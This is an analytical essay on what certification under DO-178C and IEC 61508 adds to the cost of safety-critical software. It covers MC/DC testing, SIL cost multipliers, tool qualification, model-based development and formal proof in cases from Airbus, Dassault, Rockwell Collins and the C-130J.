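Comparing finished Level A and Level B software might show what the extra rigour achieves, but the only public comparison is disputed. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reviewed the use of static analysis, which examines code without running it, on British military aircraft. The review found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code. German worked for the defence research company QinetiQ and was arguing that static analysis is still needed even when code is tested.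 Daniels, in a mailing-list discussion called *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), called QinetiQ's analysis flawed. Daniels had helped analyse the software of the C-130J transport aircraft, and said that schedule pressure had forced the analysts to start before anyone had tested the code. Another engineer asked whether that was true of all the code or only of the parts Daniels had seen. If it was true of all the code, the comparison cannot show whether MC/DC is effective, because testing had not yet removed any errors.

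### How the way a program is written changes the cost

Two programs that behave identically can need very different numbers of tests for MC/DC. The thrust reverser rule from earlier, (A or B) and C, shows why. A programmer can write it in one line or split it in two:

X = A or B

deploy = X and C

Here A is weight on the wheels, B is spinning wheels and C is the pilot's lever. Suppose the requirement was that both A and B must be true, but the programmer wrote "or" by mistake. The four tests below achieve MC/DC on the two-line version.

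| A | B | C | Deploy, as coded with "or" | Deploy, as required with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | yes |
| true | false | false | no | no |
| false | true | false | no | no |
| false | false | true | no | no |

The last two columns are identical, so every test passes and the mistake goes undetected. X has the wrong value in the second and third tests, but the pilot hasn't pulled the lever, so the outcome doesn't change. MC/DC on the one-line version requires a test in which A and C are true and B is false. In that test, the reversers would deploy when they shouldn't, and the tester would see the error.

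In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2016), Gay, Rajan and colleagues measured this effect on four systems from Rockwell Collins. Two were parts of a display manager, which decides what appears on the cockpit screens, and two were parts of a flight guidance system. They produced two equivalent versions of each system, one with many short expressions and one with fewer, longer ones. They automatically generated tests for each version until they reached the maximum achievable MC/DC, then planted hundreds or thousands of faults and counted how many the tests caught. The table gives medians over 100 sets of tests and counts a fault as found only if it changed the system's outputs.

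| System | Tests needed, short expressions | Tests needed, long expressions | Faults found, short | Faults found, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 68% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 69 | 250 | 85% | 89% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 68 | 334 | 51% | 86% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 28 | 63 | 61% | 75% |

Long expressions needed two to seventeen times as many tests as short ones. Those tests found more faults in all four systems, though the gain for the second part of the display manager was small. When the researchers checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the short versions did slightly better. But checking that way would require a tester to work out the right values of up to several hundred variables for each test.

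Developers therefore have an economic incentive to write short expressions, which Gay and colleagues call a way to "cheat" MC/DC. Programmers may also write them simply because they are often easier to read. HETE-2's programmers avoided compound conditions by nesting one "if" inside another, which kept the cost of MC/DC low, but Dupuy and Leveson thought this style made the logic harder to follow and more prone to error.

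The ratios in the table probably exaggerate the cost difference on a real project. A program wrote these tests to achieve coverage, whereas engineers on a DO-178C project start from the requirements and would have written many of the necessary tests anyway. Even so, the experiment helps explain why engineers in 1999 disagreed so much about the value of MC/DC, since a firm whose code had longer expressions would pay more for it and find more errors.

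### Verification's share of the total

Engineers often say that verification takes half or more of the effort on certified software. Brat's *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* puts verification and validation at 75% of the cost of developing a new airliner's software, and attributes this mainly to DO-178B's reliance on testing and MC/DC. Brat, who led software engineering research at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives no source for the figure. Brat's slides, *Advanced Software V&V for Civil Aviation and Autonomy*, give 40–50% instead. A chart beside that range assigns 50% of a typical project's cost to software verification and 20% to software development, which makes verification 71% of the software cost. Brat's group was building tools to make verification cheaper, so a high figure helped to justify its research.

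Other versions of the claim are no better supported. *Testing Critical Software* puts testing, verification and validation at 25–50% of development cost, based on first-hand experience and a 1984 book. The book came out eight years before DO-178B (1992), so nothing in it can reflect the cost of MC/DC under that standard. Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, a Lockheed Martin presentation, says that testing accounts for over a third of the cost of developing a system. This is a share of the whole system's cost, not the software's. Feiler (2018), in a Carnegie Mellon University talk, gives 50% of total system development cost, but for software rework after the first stage of testing. Rework means repairing faults, and more careful verification might reduce it.

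No public project accounts appear to support any of these figures. Harpia's team peaked at 55 people during verification, which suggests that verification took a large share of the effort, but headcount doesn't show how many hours it took. The 40% from the HETE-2 study was measured, but it is a share of testing time, on a program that did not have to meet the standard. "Half or more" is plausible for Level A, and the engineers who repeat it have seen many projects, but it is still an impression.

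Even a reliable figure for verification's share of total cost would not show how much compliance adds. If verification is 75% of the total, Brat's figure, and DO-178C raises costs by 40%, the top of Hilderman's range, then compliance accounts for 29% of the total. If all of that went on verification, the firm would still have paid for the other 46 percentage points of verification anyway. With the 150% increase from the Eurocontrol report, compliance would account for 60% of the total, and the firm might have paid for as little as 15 points of verification without the standard.

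### Coverage tools since 1999

Many respondents to the 1999 survey asked for inexpensive tools to help with MC/DC, and several said that their costs had fallen once they had some. More tools soon came on the market. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) lists 31 commercial tools that measured some form of structural coverage, most of which offered MC/DC. Santhanam and colleagues also ran trial programs through three of the tools and found anomalies in all three, partly because the industry still disagreed about how to define the coverage measures. They still described coverage work as labour-intensive and costly.

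Later tools automated more specialised work. At Level A, developers may have to show that the compiler has not introduced logic that is absent from the source code. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska developed a tool for this while verifying an Airbus control system, and describe it in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*. Certification authorities accepted the method for Level A.

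The savings from such tools are limited. A coverage tool can report that a condition never affected the outcome, but an engineer still has to find out whether the fault lies in the tests, the requirements or the code. Dupuy and Leveson had good tools and described the measurement itself as quick, but coverage work took 40% of their testing time. Software can also generate the missing tests, as it did for Gay and colleagues, but under DO-178C, tests generated from the code cannot replace requirements-based ones.

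Tools have therefore probably made MC/DC cheaper than it was in 1999, but nobody seems to have repeated the survey's questions about individual activities, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The nearest successor is a poll in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA that ran from 2011 to 2014. Almost half of the respondents said software assurance increased cost, and 57% said it reduced errors. Both results concern assurance as a whole rather than individual activities, and only 64 of the 490 people invited gave usable answers. Leveson also worked on the 1999 survey and the satellite study, so much of the public evidence on what these activities cost and achieve comes from a small group of researchers.

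## What IEC 61508 adds to the cost of software

Nobody seems to have published the hours spent on an IEC 61508 project, whether in rail, nuclear power or the process industries, in the detail available for Harpia's flight controls. The public estimates come from a general cost formula, or from avionics and automotive figures that a consultant has matched to SILs.

### A SIL 3 multiplier from COCOMO II

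By one estimate, software at SIL 3 takes about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product. Ganssle's *The Cost of Quality* (2012) takes this figure from a paper by Benediktsson of the University of Iceland, who used the COCOMO method to relate effort to the difficulty of verifying software at each SIL. A related paper, *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001), gives more of the reasoning.

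The paper starts from IEC 61508's tables of techniques. At SIL 1 the tables highly recommend coding standards, design reviews and tests of what the program does. SIL 2 adds semi-formal design methods and tests at the boundary values of each input. SIL 3 adds structure-based testing and fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, and SIL 4 adds formal specification and proof. The paper then matches each SIL to a minimum grade on ISO/IEC 15504, a scale from 0 to 5 for how well a firm manages its processes. SIL 1 and 2 need grade 2, SIL 3 needs grade 3 and SIL 4 needs grade 4. A comparison of the two standards supports the requirement for grade 2, but the paper assumes the other two.

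For cost, the paper reduces COCOMO II to

person-months = *a* × RELY × Size^(*b* + 0.01 × PMAT)

Size is in thousands of lines, RELY is the rating for required reliability, PMAT is the rating for process maturity, and *a* and *b* account for all other factors. RELY runs from 0.82, where a failure would cause slight inconvenience, to 1.26, where it would endanger life. A nominal product has a rating of 1, so danger to life adds 26% to the estimate.

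Even going from the lowest RELY rating to the highest gives a multiplier of only 1.54, so the figure of 1.7 must include something else. Harpia's ratings for reliability and documentation gave a combined multiplier of 1.55, and another 10% for complexity, for example, would bring that to 1.7. But the 2001 paper gives no multiplier for any SIL, and suggests extending COCOMO II to take SILs into account.

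The multiplier therefore comes from a model. The paper uses the 1999 version of COCOMO II, when the IEC had published only some parts of IEC 61508, so the projects behind its formula are hardly evidence of what compliance costs.

### Can a mature process pay for SIL 3?

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates software organisations from Level 1, where work is largely improvised, to Level 5, where the firm measures its processes and keeps improving them. According to Ganssle, Benediktsson also found that schedules at Level 4 were almost half those for nominal products. A Level 4 firm could then build a SIL 3 system with no more effort than a Level 1 firm needs for an ordinary one.

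The 2001 formula gives a much smaller saving. PMAT falls from 7.80 at the bottom of Level 1 to 1.56 at Level 4 and zero at Level 5. Because PMAT is part of the exponent, maturity affects effort more in larger programs. The table uses the paper's relative effort values, and its last column applies the multiplier of 1.7.

| Lines of code | Effort saved by moving from low Level 1 to Level 4 | SIL 3 effort at Level 4, relative to ordinary software at low Level 1 |
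|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13% | 1.47 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 1.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 35% | 1.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 44% | 0.95 |

By this formula, the saving from maturity cancels the cost of SIL 3 only at about five million lines of code. The largest of the 112 projects used to study the maturity factor had 1.26 million lines, so the last row is an extrapolation. Benediktsson's stronger result must depend on another benefit of maturity that the formula omits, such as less rework.

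Even if the stronger result is right, compliance still adds cost, because a mature firm would also build ordinary software more cheaply. Suppose an immature firm needs 100 hours for an ordinary product, and maturity saves just enough to cancel the multiplier of 1.7.

| | Ordinary product | SIL 3 product | Added by SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature firm | 100 hours | 170 hours | 70 hours |
| Mature firm | 59 hours | 100 hours | 41 hours |

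The mature firm still pays 70% more with SIL 3 than without it. Maturity reduces the hours that SIL 3 adds, but the firm also had to spend something to become mature. A formula for the effort on a single project does not include that spending. The saving could be credited to IEC 61508 only if the firm had improved its processes because of the standard.

Few firms seem to have been in a position to benefit. Benediktsson and colleagues looked at trial assessments from the 1990s under ISO/IEC 15504, in which 36% of 31 engineering processes used on highly safety-critical software reached grade 3 or above. The sample is a rough guide at best, because the firms had volunteered and the trials' four levels of harm were equated in the paper with the four SILs, which IEC 61508 defines by probability of failure. But it gives little reason to think that the mature firm in the example was typical.

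### Solcept's factors

Solcept gives simpler multipliers for embedded products, covering both software and electronics. They are relative to a "normal" product, which works under normal conditions. Structured development adds written requirements, a design description, reviews, tests and version control. The hours per line are for software only, and the dollar figures are again based on $150 an hour.

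| Development | Effort factor | Relative to structured development | Hours per line | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.33 | | |
| Structured | 3 | 1 | | |
| SIL 1 or 2 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.125–0.5 | $19–$75 |
| SIL 3 or 4 | 7 | 2.33 | 0.4–2.5 | $60–$375 |

The increase in effort depends more on how a firm normally develops software than on the SIL. At SIL 3, a firm that normally writes little down needs seven times its usual effort, while a firm with structured development needs 2.3 times. The second figure is closer to the added cost for a competent firm, and it is still well above Benediktsson's 1.7.

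None of this evidence comes from IEC 61508 projects. Solcept's sources are Hilderman's papers, the Eurocontrol report, Koopman's copy of that report's ranges, Uchenick's prices and an article on the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. Solcept judged which aircraft software levels correspond to which SILs and gave each matching pair the same factor. The hours per line for SIL 3 and 4 are the avionics rates for Levels A and B. Solcept also sells estimation tools and workshops, and readers who expect safety work to be difficult are more likely to buy them.

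Solcept's factors apply only to the part of a product that performs a safety function, so a firm that isolates this part avoids paying the higher rate for everything else. Solcept warns that the factors are too low for products with very simple safety functions, because the paperwork and the protection against hardware faults are then large compared with the function itself. It also expects that making existing software safe will take almost as much effort as writing it new, since the safety requirements usually force a deep restructuring.

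A study of projects at several SILs would be a more direct source. Myklebust, Stålhane and Haugset lectured on this subject at a safety symposium in San Diego in 2015 (*Software development cost related to different SILs in an agile development environment*), but Solcept's list of sources does not include the lecture. The lecturers had an interest in the answer because they had helped develop SafeScrum, a version of Scrum for safety-critical software that became a registered trademark the same year.

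### A SIL 2 program for the British safety regulator

A British project allows a rough check on Solcept's range. The consultancy Adelard built DUST-EXPERT, a Windows program that advises engineers on preventing dust explosions, for the UK Health and Safety Executive. *The Development of a Commercial "Shrink-Wrapped Application" to Safety Integrity Level 2* describes how Adelard followed the software part of IEC 61508 as far as it could for an advisory program, which controls no equipment.

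The finished program had 33,374 lines, and the team knew of 31 faults at the end of testing, or just under one per 1,000 lines. The account gives no hours. It does name five roles, including a safety assessor, and more than 70 formal reviews at about one a week. If five people had worked full time for 70 weeks at 35 hours a week, the project would have taken

5 × 70 × 35 = 12,250 hours, or 0.37 hours per line

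That is within Solcept's range for SIL 2 and near the fast end of Koopman's range for ordinary code. The real figure could be lower, because at least the assessor probably didn't work full time. A project starting from scratch might need more, because the regulator gave Adelard detailed requirements that the regulator had worked out with the help of a research version developed at Salford University, and because tools generated some of the code.

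Adelard also used several techniques normally associated with SIL 3, such as formal specification, at "either manageable or no extra cost", because its team already knew formal modelling. A firm without that experience would have to train or hire engineers. Adelard had an incentive to present its own work as efficient, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the cost of moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 depends heavily on what a firm's engineers already know.

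### Hardware, assessment and later changes

The avionics figures also leave out several things an IEC 61508 developer has to pay for, including the analysis of random hardware failures. If the calculated probability of failure is too high for the SIL, engineers can buy better parts, duplicate some parts or test the equipment more often. More frequent tests cost the plant's operator money for as long as the plant runs.

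An assessor independent of the development team then examines the evidence. At SIL 2 Adelard could use one of its own employees, but the standard requires more independence at higher SILs, which usually means paying an outside firm. The supplier of a component also writes a safety manual for buyers, listing the conditions under which the claimed SIL holds.

The paperwork can delay the sale. *SafeScrum*, a page by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that some manufacturers issued the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, up to six months after writing the last code. Six months is the longest delay the page reports, and SINTEF promotes its SafeScrum method as a remedy for such delays.

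Later changes to a certified system add to the cost. Many safety standards require a firm to analyze what any change could affect before making it, according to Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues in *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*. Pedersen Notander, Host and Runeson interviewed engineers at four companies in different industries and found that certification cost was related to how often the product changed, and that this limited the firms' flexibility. The initial budget for a product that needs frequent updates will therefore understate its lifetime certification cost.

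A manufacturer can spread these costs over many customers by selling a certified component. In a hypothetical case where certification adds $1 million to the cost of developing a safety controller, the manufacturer has to recover $10,000 per controller if it sells 100, but only $100 if it sells 10,000. Cost per line doesn't account for sales volume, so a cost that is trivial for a mass-produced system may be a serious burden for a one-off. Buying a certified controller also saves the customer most of the work of assessing it, though the customer must still show that the complete safety function meets its SIL.

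The software may also replace something more expensive. Malm, Vuori and colleagues point out in *Safety-critical software in machinery applications* that a pipeline can have thinner walls if a system controls the pressure well. A firm may then save more on steel than it spends on certified software, even if compliance doubles the cost of the software.

### No data linking the methods to reliability

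It is unclear how much the money spent on IEC 61508 compliance improves reliability. *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (Fenton and Neil, 1998) uses a draft of IEC 61508 as its main example. It defines a standard as effective if using it properly improves the resulting software at an acceptable cost. Fenton and Neil found no evidence that any of the more than 250 software standards they came across met this test, and most were written in a way that made their effectiveness impossible to assess.

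Fenton and Neil's main complaint was that software standards regulate the process and hardly the product. Controlling the process works in car manufacturing, where a factory makes the same product repeatedly and can check whether a process gives good results. Most software is new each time, so a good result on one project is weak evidence about the next. This criticism concerns a lack of evidence and leaves open whether the methods work. Fenton and Neil also thought standards were important and wanted to improve them.

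Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, criticises the standard for requiring only methods for software, although a SIL is a limit on the rate of dangerous failures. No one has demonstrated a connection between the methods and the failure rate, a situation Ladkin calls "disastrous". Some companies can show from decades of records that their code is good, but their results also reflect a particular culture and a stable staff, so another firm could use the same methods and do worse.

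The standard relies on methods because testing for such low failure rates takes too long. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run of about

*t* = 3 ÷ λ

For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years. SIL 3 allows one in 10 million hours, which would take about 3,400 years to demonstrate. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 3.4 years, but any change to the program during that time would undermine the result.

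Functions that act only on demand are easier to test. Adelard calculated that 3,500 successful test cases would give 95% confidence that DUST-EXPERT failed less than about once in 1,000 uses, which meets SIL 2. It ran 3,800, and all gave the expected answers. So direct evidence of reliability is sometimes affordable, at least for a program that testers can run automatically. But the expected answers came from the same formal model that the developers had turned into code, so the tests could have missed an error in the model.

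Ladkin proposes requiring a rigorous specification and a demonstration that each later stage, down to the compiled program, fulfils it. This would rule out whole classes of error, but many firms lack the necessary skills, and Ladkin doesn't estimate the cost.

The closest thing to a reply from the standard's defenders is *Using a Goal-Based Approach to Improve the IEC 61508-3 Software Safety Standard* (2015), by Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, one of whom was helping to maintain the software part of the standard. They reviewed the techniques that the standard highly recommends at SIL 3 and concluded that all of them were "just sound software engineering principles". If so, a good firm would use most of them anyway and the added cost would be modest, as Hilderman, and Wong and colleagues, also believe.

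The review was likely to reach this conclusion because the reviewers first removed the requirements that apply only to safety-critical software. One of these was traceability between the design and its verification, and more than half of the avionics engineers in the 1999 survey called the cost of traceability substantial. The reviewers also acknowledge that the standard does not say how extensively a developer must apply a technique such as boundary value analysis. A firm that already uses the technique may therefore have to apply it much more extensively to satisfy an assessor.

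The review also does not supply the missing data on reliability. It partly agrees with the critics, since it proposes replacing much of the tables with a requirement to use well-tested methods and employ competent people. That would give firms more freedom to choose cheaper methods, but someone would still have to decide what is sufficient for each SIL. The review leaves open whether that should be the developer, the customer, the assessor or the regulator.

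## Cutting the cost with qualified tools, models and proof

DO-178C already gives aircraft developers some of the freedom that those reviewers wanted for IEC 61508. A developer can ask for certification credit, which means the regulator accepts that another method satisfies an objective firms usually meet by testing or human review. Alongside DO-178C, RTCA published guidance on software tools (DO-330), models (DO-331) and mathematical proof (DO-333). Each lets the developer drop some work by providing different evidence, so the saving depends on what the new evidence costs.

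### Qualified tools

According to Santhanam and colleagues, a tool needs qualification if nobody checks its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires. A code generator doesn't need qualification if engineers review and test its output as they would handwritten code. To skip those checks, a developer has to show that the tool provides at least as much confidence as the checks would.

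*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the committee revising the standard found the old tool qualification rules needlessly hard to apply and too vague about particular kinds of tool. The committee put the new rules in a separate document, DO-330, so that other industries, such as automotive and medical devices, could use them too. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. DO-178C assigns the level according to the software level and what a fault in the tool could do.

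| Software level | Tool could put an error into the software | Tool could miss an error, and the developer also uses its results to drop other work | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Code generators belong in the first column, and tools that measure MC/DC belong in the last. A tool that checks for arithmetic overflow moves from the last column to the middle one if the developer also cites its results as a reason to run fewer robustness tests.

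At TQL-5, the developer mainly documents what the project needs the tool to do and tests that the tool does it. At TQL-1, the toolmaker has to build the code generator much as an avionics firm builds Level A software, with traceable requirements, independent reviews and MC/DC on the generator's own code. Heimdahl and colleagues say that qualifying a code generator is expensive and that modifying and requalifying one takes a long time, but they give no figure.

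A rough calculation with invented sizes shows when qualification might pay for itself. A generator of 50,000 lines, built at Harpia's $239 a line, would cost about $12 million. If half of that is the added cost of TQL-1, the maker has to recover $6 million. If skipping reviews of the generated code saved 5% on a project of Harpia's size, that would be about $2 million, so three such projects would cover the qualification. A firm that built a generator for a single aircraft would lose money, but a vendor with many customers could profit, at least until a change to the generator forced it to repeat part of the qualification.

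Qualifying a tool isn't always worthwhile, even when it has many users. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013) say in *Testing or Formal Verification* that avionics developers rarely qualify their compilers because of the effort, and rely instead on the tests and analyses that DO-178C already requires of the compiled program. Heimdahl and colleagues recommend much the same for code generators, because leaving them unqualified is far cheaper and makes them easier to change.

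### Models and the 60% claim

In model-based development, engineers describe the software with a precise model, often a diagram, that a computer can run. A tool can then turn the model into code. Esterel Technologies, which sold the SCADE modeling tools, claimed that this could cut development costs by 60%. Heimdahl and colleagues reply to each part of the claim.

| Change | Claimed saving | Reply |
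|---|---|---|
| Generate the code instead of writing it | 20% | Coding is probably closer to 5% of the cost |
| Qualify the generator and drop unit tests | 30% | The tests move to the model |
| Prove some properties and cut later testing | 10% | There is some promise here |

Unit tests check small pieces of code against the low-level requirements. The argument for dropping them started by treating a model as a set of requirements. Engineers check an aircraft system's requirements under a separate standard, ARP 4754, so they took those requirements as correct when applying DO-178B. If a qualified generator produces code that does exactly what the model does, the code must be correct too, and unit testing it would be redundant.

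Heimdahl and colleagues object that a model which a tool can turn into a running program is itself a program in another notation, and that an engineer can make the same mistakes in it. If the engineer drew an "or" where the thrust reverser requirement called for an "and", even a perfect generator would reproduce the mistake. Someone therefore has to test either the model or the code against the requirements, with MC/DC at Level A. They add that DO-331 closes the loophole by requiring developers to treat generated code like any other code.

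This objection seems right, and it removes half of the claimed saving. The dispute over the cost of coding is harder to settle. Some industry estimates put coding at 20–25% of the total cost. The 5% figure is the opinion of Heimdahl and colleagues, who say that firms keep such figures secret. Heimdahl and colleagues also expect engineers to still write the code that connects the generated part to its operating environment, which could be half of the original coding effort. On those assumptions, code generation saves between 2.5% and 12.5% of the total. The Munich prototype also used generated code, and its ordinary Level C productivity is consistent with a modest saving.

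Heimdahl and colleagues still favour models, because writing one forces engineers to settle what the requirements mean. Leveson's team modelled the requirements for TCAS II, the system that warns airliners of impending collisions, without tools to analyse the model or generate code from it. Any benefit therefore came from writing the requirements precisely, and a firm could get that benefit without qualifying any tools.

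### Tests written by a tool

A tool can also generate tests from a model or program until they reach a chosen level of coverage, such as MC/DC, which is laborious to achieve by hand. A developer whose code generator is unqualified can also run the same tests on the model and the generated code and look for differences.

Heimdahl's group at the University of Minnesota found that such tests can be surprisingly poor. In an early study, tests generated to satisfy three coverage measures were worse than random inputs at showing whether the code matched its model. In a larger study, generated tests did significantly worse than the same number of random tests on most of the systems. But they did far better on one system, which the researchers had chosen for its unusual structure.

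The likely reason is that a tool generating tests only for coverage stops at the first input that achieves it, even if that input would hide an error, as in the two-line thrust reverser rule. Heimdahl and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to be suspicious of tests generated to meet MC/DC until the developer explains how the tool chose them and how each test decides whether the program passed. They think MC/DC works better as a measure of tests written from the requirements.

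They also warn that automation can cause a loss that coverage figures would not show. An engineer who has built several flight control systems may notice, while writing a test, that the requirement makes no sense. Heimdahl and colleagues call this "collateral validation". No one has measured how many errors engineers catch this way, so it is unclear how much of an apparent saving from automation a firm later loses.

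Newer work partly addresses the first warning. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* describes a system that generates tests from models, then plants single faults in sample models to see whether the tests catch them. This is a better check than coverage, although planted faults can't reveal a missing requirement. Dormoy and Dion (2025), in *Alternative DO-178C Verification Workflow for Enhanced Productivity*, promise large savings from having SCADE write the low-level tests. Their claim that the tests can be made cheaper is easier to defend than the older claim that a qualified generator makes them unnecessary.

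### Rockwell Collins and the heading switch

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model or program has a stated property in every case the assumptions allow. A developer can use it to improve the software and then test as usual, or ask for certification credit and omit some tests.

Rockwell Collins took the first course. Heimdahl and colleagues describe its work on a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's present state with the desired one and computes pitch and roll commands. The team wrote the requirements in ordinary English and built a model by hand. Two engineers then independently translated each requirement into logic, and a small committee settled any differences. A program called a model checker then explored every possible behaviour of the model, looking for a case that broke the requirement.

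One requirement was, in effect, that Heading Select mode comes on if it is off when the pilot presses the heading switch. The engineers considered this requirement well understood and uncontroversial, but the model checker found two ways to violate it.

| Is this side of the system active? | Does a higher-priority event occur at the same moment? | Does the mode come on? | Original requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
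| Yes | No | Yes | Met |
| Yes | Yes | No | Broken |
| No | No | No | Broken |

The aircraft carries two copies of the system, one active and one on standby. The standby copy does not respond to the switch, and a more important event can override it. The model's behavior was reasonable, so the team changed the requirement to apply only when this side is active and no higher-priority event occurs at the same time, and then had to define "higher priority".

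A tester working from the original sentence would probably have tried the first row and seen the program pass. The model checker was more useful because it tried combinations that the sentence's writer hadn't considered. But the new requirement is weaker than the old one, and engineers could make almost any proof succeed by adding enough exceptions, so someone who understands the aircraft still has to decide whether each exception is safe.

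A proof can also succeed without showing anything useful. In the same project, some translated requirements used conditions defined in the model they were supposed to check. Under one of them, the flight director, which displays steering guidance to the pilot, had to be on whenever the model's condition "lateral mode manually selected" was true. If a mistake in the model had made that condition impossible, the requirement would have held no matter what the flight director did.

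Rockwell Collins later used the approach on production software, but claimed no certification credit for it and still ran all the required tests. Those tests found very few faults, so the company had little to repair and retest. Heimdahl and colleagues report "significant" cost savings but give no amount. Late changes also became cheaper, because the team could revise the logic and rerun the checker before turning to thousands of tests.

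In a Lockheed Martin study of flight control software, Storm reports that model checking found subtle errors that are hard to find by testing, such as intermittent failures, and found them during design, when repairs are cheapest.

### Proof instead of unit tests at Airbus

Airbus asked for the credit and, as Moy and colleagues describe, replaced unit tests with "unit proof" for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. During design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, which states what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards. In an invented example, the contract for a function that limits bank angle requires an output between −30 and 30 degrees for any input between −90 and 90 degrees. After a programmer writes the function in C, a proof tool tries to show that the code fulfils the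 contract for every permitted input.

Structural coverage has no meaning for a proof, which doesn't run the code. But coverage analysis also reveals missing requirements and dead code, so DO-333 calls for other evidence on those points, and Moy and colleagues list four activities that provide it.

| What the developer must show | How Airbus shows it |
|---|---|
| The proof covers each requirement fully | The tool proves the contract for all permitted inputs, and engineers verify every assumption |
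| The requirements are complete | The tool checks that the contract covers every input, and an engineer checks that it fixes every output |
| Data flows only as the design intended | The tool extracts the flows from the code, and an engineer compares them with the design |
| No code lacks a requirement | An independent reviewer searches for code that can never run |

Airbus must also show that the compiler preserved the properties the tool proved, since the proof concerns the source code and the aircraft runs the compiled program. It still tests how the parts work together, because it writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language. Moy and colleagues say that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing even with the additional activities, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. They don't give figures in hours for Airbus.

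Heimdahl and colleagues, who reviewed the same experience, say that proof saves nothing compared with testing the first time a team applies it to a module, because writing contracts, justifying assumptions and searching for dead code all cost money. The team saves money when the code changes, because it can update the contract and run the proof again instead of revising and repeating a large set of tests.

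### A person-month per release at Dassault

The French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation used proof experimentally on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, according to Moy and colleagues, who include engineers from Dassault and Airbus. Dassault wanted to check that abnormal inputs could not break assumptions inside the program. It had never tested for this because the tests would have been costly to design and inconclusive, so its engineers had argued the point by hand. Heimdahl and colleagues give a different account, grouping Dassault with Airbus as a firm that replaced unit tests.

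The software units averaged about 50,000 lines, and Dassault had to prove a few hundred assertions, most of them limits on the range of a number. One tool proved about 85% of the assertions by tracking the possible range of each value through the program. Another proved the rest by logical deduction.

The manual analysis took about a person-month for every release of the software. Setting up the proof also took about a person-month, so it saved nothing on the first release. The independent verification team could then rerun the proof on later releases without help, until a major change to the algorithms required revising the assertions. Dassault put the gain at about one person-month per release, so it would have saved about nine person-months over ten releases without such a change.

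A person-month of 152 hours at $150 an hour costs $22,800, and Harpia's project took 1,780 person-months. Dassault automated only one activity, so its result gives little indication of how much a firm could save by replacing all its unit tests. But it is the only figure in hours or months from either company, and it is far too small to support claims that proof drastically cuts the cost of certification.

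These accounts also come from people with a stake in the method. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells proof tools, and the Airbus and Dassault engineers had helped revise DO-178. That makes their admission that a single release brings no gain more credible.

### SPARK on the C-130J

Much larger savings appear in accounts of the Lockheed C-130J, whose main computers run about 200,000 lines of code. Lockheed wrote most of the mission computer's software in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that removes ambiguous features so that a tool can analyse the code before anyone runs it. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a brochure from the company that sold the tool, lists Lockheed's claims:

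- ten times better code quality than the industry norm for Level A
- four times the productivity of earlier comparable programmes
- half the development cost of typical code that isn't safety-critical

Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, adds that Lockheed saved 80% of its expected budget for MC/DC testing.

*Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) explains how such a saving could arise. In its simplified version of a real error, a function determined whether an alert should ring a bell in the cockpit. The programmer handled "warning" (ring) and "advisory" (don't ring) but forgot "caution", so for a caution the function returned whatever value was already in memory. The computer treated almost any such value as "ring", which was correct for a caution. Tests of the faulty case therefore nearly always passed, and engineers searched for a week without finding the cause. SPARK's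 analysis tool found it in 20 minutes. By removing such errors before testing began, Lockheed avoided repeating expensive tests after each repair.

The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't show that SPARK produced the 80% saving. Chapman, who worked for Praxis, writes that SPARK "cannot take all the credit". Lockheed also had mature processes, wrote its requirements as precise tables and could generate tests directly from them. The saving didn't come from proof either, because before MC/DC testing Lockheed had used only SPARK's simplest analysis, which tracks how data moves through a program.

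If four times the productivity means a quarter of the cost, the claims about cost and productivity can both hold only if ordinary Level A code costs twice as much as non-critical code. A quarter of the Level A cost would then equal half the non-critical cost, as claimed. That ratio matches the common opinion that Ganssle reports. Amey, however, says that people often put the difference at a factor of five, which would make Lockheed's code 1.25 times as expensive as non-critical code. Half of Koopman's range for ordinary embedded software would be about $13–$25 a line, below every Level A estimate quoted earlier.

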